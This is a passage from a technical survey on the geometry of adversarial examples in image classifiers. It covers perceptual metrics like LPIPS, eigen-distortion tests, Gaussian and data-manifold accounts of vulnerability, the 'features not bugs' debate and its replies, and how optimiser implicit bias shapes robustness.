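For a small step δ, the LPIPS distance is approximately ‖Jδ‖, where J contains the derivatives of φ. Its square is δᵀJᵀJδ, so LPIPS behaves locally like the pullback metric G = JᵀJ. The steepest attack step within a small LPIPS budget is therefore proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the attack's loss. This is a natural gradient on the input, but its metric comes from thousands of internal features, whereas the input Fisher metric depends only on the classifier's output probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues derive this step and approximate it without building the matrix. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), adds a penalty to the loss whenever the image exceeds the budget.

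To test whether LPIPS distance matches what people notice, researchers collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference, and even LPIPS computed with an untrained network correlated better than ℓ2 distance. These correlations were calculated from averages for each attack and strength, so they don't show how well LPIPS ranks individual images.

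Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers against perturbed images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the originals. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack bends the image slightly and the recolouring attack changes its colours. "All four" is the share of images classified correctly under all four of the attacks listed before it.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
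|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| The worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| LPIPS from the classifier itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Training against LPIPS perturbations protected networks from attacks not used in training. It did at least as well against four attacks combined as training on all four did, and took a quarter of the time. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the combination also included a JPEG attack, accuracy against all of them was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with measurements of the attacks, which show that changes people notice at similar rates have very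 different ℓp sizes but similar LPIPS sizes. A moderate LPIPS budget can therefore include all of them.

Along with its broader protection, the AlexNet version had lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training, by 15 points on clean images and 20 points against ℓ∞ attacks. Both versions also remained highly vulnerable to the kind of attack they were trained to resist, classifying at most 9.8% of images correctly under LPA.

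### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An attacker might find an image that looks different to people but lies within the LPIPS budget, which would break label preservation. An invisible change might also produce a large LPIPS distance, so the budget would exclude a perturbation it should cover. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS and a newer distance, DreamSim, are both vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

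The problem is most direct when the distance comes from the classifier being trained, as in the fourth row of the table. The distance then changes during training, which could in principle lower the loss by shrinking the set of permitted images instead of making the network more robust. The good results against other attacks suggest that this shrinking was not the main effect.

Laidlaw and colleagues' study with people offers some reassurance about deliberate attacks. The correlation of 0.94 covers images from both of their own attacks, which produce changes close to the LPIPS limit. But those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, and the researchers did not search for the most visible change that LPIPS would rate as small.

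Researchers have since tried to make these distances robust to adversarial attacks. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the distance, and LipSim trains a network whose output can't change faster than its input, which allows a robustness guarantee. The 2025 paper on CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, describes both methods and builds its own distances from adversarially robust versions of CLIP. Such methods still tend to rely on pixel norms, because adversarial training needs a perturbation budget and a limit on how fast the output changes needs a measure of change in the input. But here the norms only have to identify some changes that are certainly too small to matter, and a small ℓp budget can do that.

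Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general limit. They say a distance is aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. With such a distance, we could classify any image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest one. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as classifying the images.

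But a threat model needs much less than a perfect distance. It has to preserve labels within a small region and cover the changes people overlook. It doesn't have to place two very different photographs of dogs closer to each other than to a cat. The proof rules out a perfect distance as a shortcut to classification, but it doesn't show that a good perceptual budget is impossible.

LPIPS is still widely used. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) uses it to judge adversarial images. As a rule of thumb, the paper takes a distance below 0.2 to mean that the images look similar and one above 0.3 to mean that people can clearly see the difference. Using fixed thresholds like these assumes that the distance is equally reliable in every direction.

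### Testing a metric where it is most extreme

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, test that assumption. They start with a model of vision, which turns an image x into a list of responses f(x), and suppose that random noise of fixed strength affects each response. The Fisher information matrix with respect to the image is then

G = JᵀJ

where J now contains the derivatives of f. It limits how well any observer who relies on those noisy responses can detect a change. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the smallest detectable change is at least β/√λ, where β depends on the noise. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues are 10,000 and 1, and people come equally close to the limit in both directions, the least visible distortion should need 100 times the amplitude of the most visible one.

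These two eigenvectors are the model's *eigen-distortions*. Experimenters can test just these two, since an image has far too many directions to test them all. Berardino and colleagues computed the eigen-distortions of several models for six photographs and asked people to pick out the distorted version from a pair. They varied the amplitude to find each person's threshold, the level at which that person was right 75% of the time, and scored each model by the ratio of the thresholds for its two distortions. If a model matches human vision, people should detect the distortion it predicts is most visible at a low amplitude and the one it predicts is least visible only at a high amplitude. Under plain ℓ2 distance, all directions are equally visible, so the predicted ratio is 1.

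The first experiment compared the sensitivity of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, with that of ten human observers. The network's early layers predicted human sensitivity better than its deeper ones. The distortions predicted to be least visible were generally easier for people to detect when the prediction came from a deeper layer. A network that keeps only what it needs to name an object may discard details that people can see. A distance computed from its deeper layers would then be small for some visible changes.

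The most telling comparison is between two of the models that Berardino and colleagues fitted to a database of people's ratings of distorted images. One was a general-purpose convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and the other had 12 parameters and imitated early stages of human vision, including the way cells adjust to local brightness and contrast. On new images from the same database, the large network's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 and the small model's at 0.82. When 19 observers viewed the eigen-distortions, the small model did substantially better than the large network, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, even though VGG16 had not been trained on the ratings.

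A high correlation on typical distortions can therefore hide large errors in particular directions, and an attacker will look for those directions. This makes the 0.94 for LPIPS less reassuring than it seems. The eigen-distortion test is also limited. It covers six photographs, with two directions for each, and its score increases with the ratio of thresholds, whether or not that ratio matches the model's prediction. Because the test measures when people can detect a change, a budget based on it would suit the perceptual threat model better than the unrestricted one.

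If two models have similar eigen-distortions, the test can't separate them, even if their sensitivities to other distortions differ. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) instead choose one pair of distortions to separate a whole set of models. For each model they take the logarithm of the ratio of its sensitivities to the two distortions, and they choose the pair that makes this number vary most across the models. They applied the method to the 12-parameter model and three simplified versions of it, and the resulting distortions distinguished all four. The full model and the simplest one seemed closest to human vision, but Feather and colleagues judged this by looking at the images and did not measure thresholds.

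They also applied the method to ordinary and adversarially trained networks and found distortions that affect one kind more than the other. Measuring how visible those distortions are to people would show whether adversarial training brings a network's local metric closer to that of human vision.

Colour is easier because it has only three dimensions and experimenters can measure thresholds in many directions around each colour. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses the Fisher information of a model of V1, the first cortical area to process vision, as a metric on colours. Just-noticeable differences then form an ellipsoid around each colour, narrow in the directions where the simulated neurons carry the most information.

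## Metrics taken from the data

Training data can also provide a metric for perturbations. If natural inputs hardly vary in some direction, a small step in that direction is unusual and may carry a lot of information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because this measure of size differs from the norm that limits the adversary.

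### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues make the argument precise for two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs from class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ is then a metric that comes from the data. The length of a step d under this metric,

√(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

is the *Mahalanobis distance* between the step's two ends. When Σ is diagonal, it measures movement along each coordinate in standard deviations.

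Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The two class means are two standard deviations apart in each coordinate, and a classifier using either coordinate alone would be 84% accurate. Without scaling by the standard deviations, however, the means are 2 apart in x₁ and only 0.2 apart in x₂.

The most accurate linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 10). The table compares it with a classifier that uses μ as its weights.

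| Weights | Accuracy | ℓ2 distance from mean to boundary | Mahalanobis distance from mean to boundary | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack, 0.2 | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 92% | 0.20 | 1.41 | 50% | 2% |
| (1, 0.1) | 84% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 79% | 69% |

The more accurate classifier is far more vulnerable in ℓ2 but more robust in the data's own metric, the Mahalanobis distance. For any classifier in this model whose boundary passes at Mahalanobis distance m from each mean, the accuracy is Φ(m), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below m. An attack with a Mahalanobis budget of r lowers the accuracy to Φ(m − r). Both accuracies increase with m, so ranking classifiers by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by robustness in this metric.

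For the accurate classifier, the gradient of the score is (1, 10), so the steepest Euclidean step is almost entirely along x₂. Under the metric Σ⁻¹, the steepest direction is Σ(1, 10) = (1, 0.1), which points along the line joining the two class means. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget can cross the boundary with a step that looks tiny in pixels but is about two standard deviations of the data.

This explains more than the input Fisher metric, which describes a network's sensitivity without giving a reason for it. Here the large weight on x₂ follows from the data, because no classifier can gain the last 8 points of accuracy without using x₂.

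### Three theorems

Theorem 1 in Ilyas and colleagues measures the damage an adversary can do to a model that has learned the true μ and Σ. The adversary pays a price C for each unit of squared ℓ2 size. (The paper prints the penalty without the square, but its formula follows from the squared version.) Up to a constant factor, the average loss rises by

Σᵢ [ (Cσᵢ²/(Cσᵢ² − 1))² − 1 ]

where σᵢ² is the variance of the data in direction i and C exceeds 1/σᵢ² for every i. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, in which case Σ⁻¹ is a multiple of the Euclidean metric. In the example with C = 200, the sum is 3.01, and x₂ contributes 3.00 of it. If both variances were 0.505, which keeps the total the same, the sum would be 0.04.

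Ilyas and colleagues say that vulnerability arises "exactly" as a misalignment of the two metrics, which is stronger than the theorem because the sum stays above zero even when the metrics agree. The formula also doesn't contain μ, because the loss measures how untypical an input is of its class, regardless of whether a classifier gets it wrong. For example, with C = 200, the optimal attack on an input of class +1 with x₂ = 0.2 moves x₂ to 0.3, which raises this loss but makes the correct classification more secure. The ℓ2 distances in the table are closer to what people usually mean by vulnerability.

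Theorem 2 describes what a model learns if an adversary perturbs its training data in ℓ2. It still learns the true means, but its covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ falls as the budget grows. This is the covariance of the perturbed data, which the adversary has spread out. A small variance grows by a larger factor than a large one, so Σᵣ becomes more like a multiple of the identity. In the example, the formula gives:

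| Typical ℓ2 size of training perturbations | Weights, scaled so that the first is 1 | Accuracy | ℓ2 distance from mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 92% | 0.20 |
| 0.06 (λ = 100) | (1, 3.9) | 90% | 0.35 |
| 0.29 (λ = 10) | (1, 0.87) | 86% | 0.82 |
| Very large | (1, 0.1) | 84% | 1.00 |

The theorem guarantees the formula only when the budget is below some unspecified value, and only for a relaxed problem that matches the original in high dimensions. The two-dimensional figures are therefore illustrations. They show robust training moving from the data's metric towards the adversary's and losing accuracy as it does. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe robust training as imposing a prior on which features a classifier may use.

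Theorem 3 shows that, in the worst case over all possible means, robust training reduces the angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the two means. In the example, this angle falls from 79 to 35 degrees at λ = 10. This may be why the input gradients of robust networks look more like recognisable objects.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also need a version of the idea that applies to real networks, because photographs aren't drawn from two Gaussians. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an adversary perturbs every input within the budget.

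For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows how the two norms enter. If f(x) = aᵀx/√(aᵀSa), where S is the covariance of all the data taken together, then

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε‖a‖* / √(aᵀSa)

where ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a under the adversary's norm. The numerator measures a by the adversary's standard and the denominator measures it by the data's. In the Gaussian example, x₁ and x₂ each have a usefulness of 0.71. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the usefulness of x₁ falls to 0.57, while that of x₂ falls to −0.71, so x₂ now points to the wrong class.

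To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the training procedure. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a second image at random and adjusted it until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the first. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label, so that only features the robust network uses should predict the label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified test set.

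| Training images | Training method | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Made with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Made with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the third set produced a partly robust network, so the training method can't be the whole cause of vulnerability. Stronger attacks with up to 2,500 steps changed this result by at most 2 points. The network was still less robust than the one used to make the images, with about 58% of that network's accuracy at the smaller budget and less than a third at the larger budget.

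In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 so that an ordinary network would classify it as the next class in the list, and then gave it that label. To a person, every image in the new training set has the wrong label. A new network trained only on this set still classified 43.7% of the original test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When they chose the target class at random, the figure was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the two figures were 64.4% and 87.9%.

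The Gaussian example reproduces this. If we move every input of class +1 by 0.4 against the accurate classifier's gradient and relabel it −1, and do the reverse for class −1, the mean of the inputs now labelled +1 is (−0.96, 0.30). So x₁ indicates the wrong class and x₂ strongly indicates the right one. The best classifier for these data has weights (−0.96, 29.8) and classifies 74% of the original inputs correctly.

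If different networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack on one should also work on others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled set. Attacks on the original network worked most often on the architectures that learned most from that set.

### What the replies found

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. According to the overview in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, and each reproduced the experiments with mislabelled images.

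An attack towards a random class might add faint traces of that class's ordinary, robust features, and a new network might learn from them. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the random-label set, well above chance, so some of the original result comes from this leakage. On the next-class set it reached 6.8%, below chance, so the 43.7% result on that set is the better evidence.

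A second reply shows that some adversarial examples involve no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still classify the image correctly. The attack succeeded 99.3% of the time in ℓ2, but only 1.7% of the perturbations fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% for ordinary projected gradient descent. A network trained on the mislabelled images from this attack classified 2.8% of the original test set correctly, compared with 33.2% for the ordinary attack. So perturbations in many directions can fool a network, and the usual attack happens to find those that also fool other networks.

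Nakkiran's artificial dataset is a direct problem for the mismatch account because overfitting is enough to make a network vulnerable on it, without any mismatch. Its images are all black or all white, with faint random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Within each colour, the data vary equally in every direction, so the data's metric agrees with the Euclidean one. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9 (with black at −1 and white at +1). But when a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

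The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, saying they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the dataset alone is responsible. They still claim that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features, and the experiments support this weaker claim well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the distinction in its terminology, using "adversarial bugs" only for samples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

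The definition of a non-robust feature also has a gap, as Goh points out. If the Gaussian example has a third coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no connection to the class, the feature x₁ + 100x₃ has a usefulness of 0.58, which a budget of 0.2 destroys. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though all of its usefulness comes from x₁ and all of its fragility from x₃. Such features cannot explain the result of the next-class experiment, because a network relying on them would have learned x₁ with the wrong sign. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a related doubt about whether features extracted from supervised classifiers are still useful in a wider context.

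### Data on a curved surface

A single covariance matrix can't describe the distribution of photographs. Averaging two pictures of a dog usually doesn't give another picture of a dog, whereas the average of two high-density points in a Gaussian also has high density. Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a *data manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An *on-manifold* perturbation moves an image along this surface, and an *off-manifold* perturbation moves it off the surface, usually at right angles under the Euclidean metric.

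A flat manifold is a limiting case of the Gaussian model. Let the means be ±(1, s) and the standard deviations 1 and s. The best classifier is 92% accurate for every s, but the ℓ2 distance from each mean to the decision boundary is about 2s when s is small. As s shrinks, the data approach a line, and the classifier becomes more vulnerable to steps away from that line.

To compute with a curved manifold, researchers train a generative model, whose decoder turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image dec(z). If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small step dz in the code moves the image by J dz. Pulling the pixel metric back to the codes gives the matrix JᵀJ, which measures distance along the surface. Suppose the decoder draws a circle of radius 1 and the codes are angles in radians. The points with codes 0 and 6.2 are only 0.08 apart in a straight line but 6.2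 apart along this arc. For very small steps, however, JᵀJ gives the same length as ℓ2. It excludes steps off the manifold but doesn't reweight the others.

Measuring the length of the code reweights directions in the data space. For a Gaussian class, we can write x = μ + Σ^(1/2)z, where the code z is a standard Gaussian. The Euclidean length of z is then the Mahalanobis distance from x to μ. For a curved manifold, a norm on the code is the natural replacement for the Mahalanobis distance, although it depends on how the generative model scales its codes.

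Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured perturbations by the change in a generative model's latent code. They trained one model per class, limited the change in each entry of the code to 0.3, and searched for codes whose images a classifier got wrong. They also built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, with known shifts, rotations and other distortions, so that they knew its manifold exactly. On-manifold adversarial examples existed for every dataset but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes also looked meaningful, such as one that removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and another that removed the collar of a pullover.

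Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples left the data manifold almost at right angles. When they projected attacked letters back onto the known manifold, they nearly always got the original image. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. For handwritten characters with 784 pixels, they approximated the manifold by a subspace through 50 neighbouring images. The part of a random perturbation perpendicular to a 50-dimensional subspace would have about 97% of the perturbation's length.

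Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalising well. This follows partly from their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example, which requires the original label to remain the most probable one at the perturbed image under the true data distribution. A classifier that always chose the most probable label would have no such examples, so each one is a point where the classifier does worse than the best possible classifier. By the same standard, the ℓ2 attack on the accurate Gaussian classifier isn't adversarial, because the perturbed input is more likely to come from the other class. It is adversarial only to someone who judges by x₁ and can't see x₂.

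### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training produces off-manifold vulnerability in two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly towards the whole image manifold, then more slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A network can keep the dimples shallow if its output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. The nearest adversarial example then lies a short way "above" or "below" an image, which would explain why the perturbation is small and looks like noise. Adversarial training would simply deepen the dimples.

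They observed both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. For real images, they approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into k numbers and rebuild it. They then ran projected gradient descent with each step confined either to the manifold or to the directions perpendicular to it. Off-manifold attacks had to move the image only 1% to 3% farther than unconstrained attacks. On-manifold attacks had to move it several times as far, but so would attacks confined to a random surface of the same dimension. If the gradient has no special relation to the surface, only about √(k/n) of the gradient's length lies along the surface, where n is the number of pixel values, so the attack must go about √(n/k) times as far.

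| Dataset | ℓ2 distance, unconstrained | ℓ2 distance, on-manifold | Ratio | Ratio for a random surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The ratio exceeds its random value only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks were more sensitive along the manifold than expected by chance, contrary to the model's prediction. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern in their own measurements of the angle between perturbations and the manifold. They suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can classify its images, but that doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

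The autoencoders are also imprecise at the scale of the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an original image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the size of the perturbations. The surface may therefore run in a different direction at the reconstruction than it does near the original.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that input gradients are randomly oriented relative to the manifold at first, quickly align with it early in training, and become less aligned as the network fits its labels more closely. Training may therefore also differ from the account in which the decision boundary first settles along the manifold, since under that account the gradients should turn perpendicular to the manifold early on.

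Shamir and colleagues also propose an explanation for the mislabelled-image experiment. The perturbed images form a shifted manifold, and a new network fits its boundary to that manifold, forms its own dimples, and ends up with nearly the old boundary. But Nakkiran's perturbations also cross the old network's boundary, and training on them doesn't recover the original labels. The explanation therefore works only if different networks share the same "up" and "down" directions. Shamir and colleagues name the transfer of attacks between networks as their main open problem.

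They associate off-manifold directions with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Strictly, this can't be right, because a direction in which natural images never vary can't help predict their class. In the Gaussian example, x₂ is useful because the data do vary along it, though only a tenth as much as along x₁. An autoencoder that kept only one number would drop x₂, and the attack along (1, 10) would then count as almost entirely off-manifold. Whether a feature is on or off the manifold depends on how much small variation the approximation discards. A metric such as Σ⁻¹ avoids this cut-off by giving each direction a weight.

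### Making gradients follow the data

If steep gradients in low-variance directions cause vulnerability, aligning gradients with the data's main directions of variation should reduce it. In *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) report that this alignment reduces vulnerability to attacks that follow gradients. Earlier work had shown the converse, that adversarial training aligns gradients in this way, and *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* found that it improved alignment on every task tested.

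*Persistent Classification* (2024) compared adversarial training with training that aligns a network's gradients with the data, using a version of the handwritten digits. Training for alignment made networks slightly more robust to the fast gradient sign method and to projected gradient descent. Adversarial training helped much more, even though it produced gradients slightly less aligned with the data than training for alignment did. Most of the gain from adversarial training must therefore come from something other than alignment.

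One reason is that alignment concerns only the gradient's direction. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses a linear approximation of the model to prove that, for small noise, having gradients along the manifold is equivalent to being insensitive to off-manifold noise relative to overall sensitivity. A network can satisfy this condition perfectly and still have a decision boundary very close to its training images, if the shortest path to that boundary runs along the manifold.

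### When the metric is unknown

We know Σ in the Gaussian example, but for natural images we have to estimate it. Σ⁻¹ depends most on the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate. A covariance matrix computed from N images has rank at most N − 1, so for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values, a class would need more than 150,528 images for its matrix to have an inverse. Damping or a small generative model makes the calculation possible, but only by replacing or discarding the small variations that, according to the mismatch account, cause vulnerability. So nobody can compute the mismatch for a photograph and check whether it predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of the account, that fragile patterns in the data help to predict labels, but they did not measure the metric.

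Some recent work compares dimensions instead of distances. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) looks at all the images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class, including ones that look like noise to people. It finds that this set has about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while the set of natural images that people would put in a class has about 20. It argues that the network's set fills so much of the space that every other image lies close to it. But a set can have a high dimension and still be far from some images. The images with an average brightness above 0.99 form a set with all 3,072 dimensions, and a black image is about 55 away from it in ℓ2. A ten-class network's surfaces of constant output also generally have at least 3,063 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust.

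Even an exact data metric would leave some vulnerability unexplained. Stutz and colleagues knew the true manifold of their letters, and they still found that small changes in font-preserving distortion could produce letters on the manifold that the network misread. Those attacks moved only in directions present in the data, so the networks had not learned the classes well enough.

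## How the metric used in training affects robustness

The metric used in training can affect which attacks succeed, even though attacks change the inputs rather than the weights. This can happen when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, because the metric then influences which of them training reaches. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its *implicit bias*.

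### Which separating line training finds

Suppose a linear classifier with score wᵀx and labels y = ±1 can separate its training points perfectly. Under the exponential loss, exp(−y wᵀx), lengthening a w that separates them always lowers the loss, so w grows without limit during training and only its direction settles. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that steepest descent with small enough steps tends towards the direction with the largest *margin*. The margin is the smallest value of y wᵀx over the training points, divided by the norm of w, using the same norm that measures the training steps. The result holds for any norm and any starting weights.

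The argument is short for infinitely small steps:

- Let L be the total loss, γ the largest possible margin, and v weights of norm one that achieve it. The negative gradient is Σ exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ) yᵢxᵢ, and its dot product with v is at least γL. The gradient's dual norm D is therefore at least γL too.
- Steepest descent lowers L at the rate D² and lengthens w at a rate of at most D. So log(1/L) grows at the rate D²/L, which is at least γD, or γ times the growth of ‖w‖.
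- No single point's loss exceeds L, so every y wᵀx is at least log(1/L). Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that the margin ends up no lower than γ, and it can't be higher.

The same margin measures robustness. A perturbation δ changes the score wᵀx by at most the norm of δ times the dual norm of w, so a point's distance to the boundary, measured in the same norm as δ, is y wᵀx divided by that dual norm. Descent under one norm on the weights therefore maximises the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary, measured in the dual norm on the inputs. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) derives this by combining the 2018 theorem with an older result from robust optimisation.

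With two training points, (3, 1) labelled +1 and (−3, −1) labelled −1, the negative gradient always points along (3, 1), and each update rule produces a different step from it.

| Training rule | Norm on the weights | Final direction of w | ℓ∞ distance to boundary | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | **3.16** | 3.33 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (1, 0) | **3** | 3 | 3 |
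| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.83 | **4** |

Each training rule gives the most protection against perturbations measured in the dual of the norm that defines the rule. Sign descent here gives the most protection against ℓ1 attacks and the least against the fast gradient sign method, even though it uses the same formula as that method.

Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than points. The gaps between training methods widened as the ratio of dimensions to points grew. They also showed that a tiny penalty on the corresponding norm of the weights leads to the same classifier. Unlike adversarial training, neither approach requires choosing a perturbation budget in advance.

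Gradient descent can take a very long time to approach its limit. If it starts from w = (0, 5) in the example, w has only reached (2.85, 5.95) by the time the total loss has fallen to one millionth. The weights still point mostly along the second coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is 2.20 instead of the limiting value of 3.16. When training stops, the starting weights can therefore matter as much as the metric.

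The theorem also applies only to training points, not new inputs, and it assumes separable data. In the two-Gaussian example of the previous section, the classes overlap, so with unlimited data the cross-entropy loss has a single minimum. Every descent method that converges to that minimum produces the same fragile classifier, whatever its metric.

### The same rule in a different network

Changing the architecture can alter the bias as much as changing the optimiser. Suppose the weights in the example are written as w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and plain gradient descent is run on u from a positive starting point. With infinitely small steps, log u₁ grows three times as fast as log u₂, so the direction of w approaches (1, 0), the most robust choice against ℓ∞ attacks. In terms of w, this is natural gradient descent under a metric with diagonal entries 1/(4w₁) and 1/(4w₂). A Riemannian metric that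 varies from point to point can therefore have the same bias as the ℓ1 norm, even though no Riemannian metric produces that norm.

Faghri and colleagues find a comparable effect in two-layer linear convolutional networks, which gradient descent makes as robust as possible to perturbations whose strength is limited at every frequency. Deep networks don't seem to benefit much from this. An attack with the same kind of limit, set to 20/255, reduced every CIFAR-10 model they tested to almost zero accuracy, including models trained to resist other attacks.

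*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis of steepest descent to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. But a large margin relative to a network's weights does not guarantee a large distance from inputs to the decision boundary. In the u² network, gradient descent tends towards a large margin in the ℓ2 norm of u, and the resulting classifier is best against ℓ∞ attacks, not ℓ2 attacks.

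Analyses of Adam's bias reach different conclusions. *Flavors of Margin* cites a proof that Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent in homogeneous networks, and a later analysis of linear models in which it behaves like sign descent. The later analysis omits a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator of each step to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are far smaller than this constant, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and Adam's steps follow the plain gradient. Few training runs last that long, so sign descent probably describes Adam better in practice.

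### Ordinary training with SGD and Adam

The most extensive comparison under ordinary training comes from Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They trained networks on seven image datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp, chose learning rates by accuracy on clean validation images, and averaged three runs. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10:

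| Optimiser | Clean | Gaussian noise, variance 0.007 | ℓ2 attack, 0.2 | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.2% | 68.7% | 37.6% | 21.3% |
| Adam | 90.7% | 58.5% | 29.6% | 13.9% |
| RMSProp | 90.5% | 61.5% | 25.5% | 14.0% |

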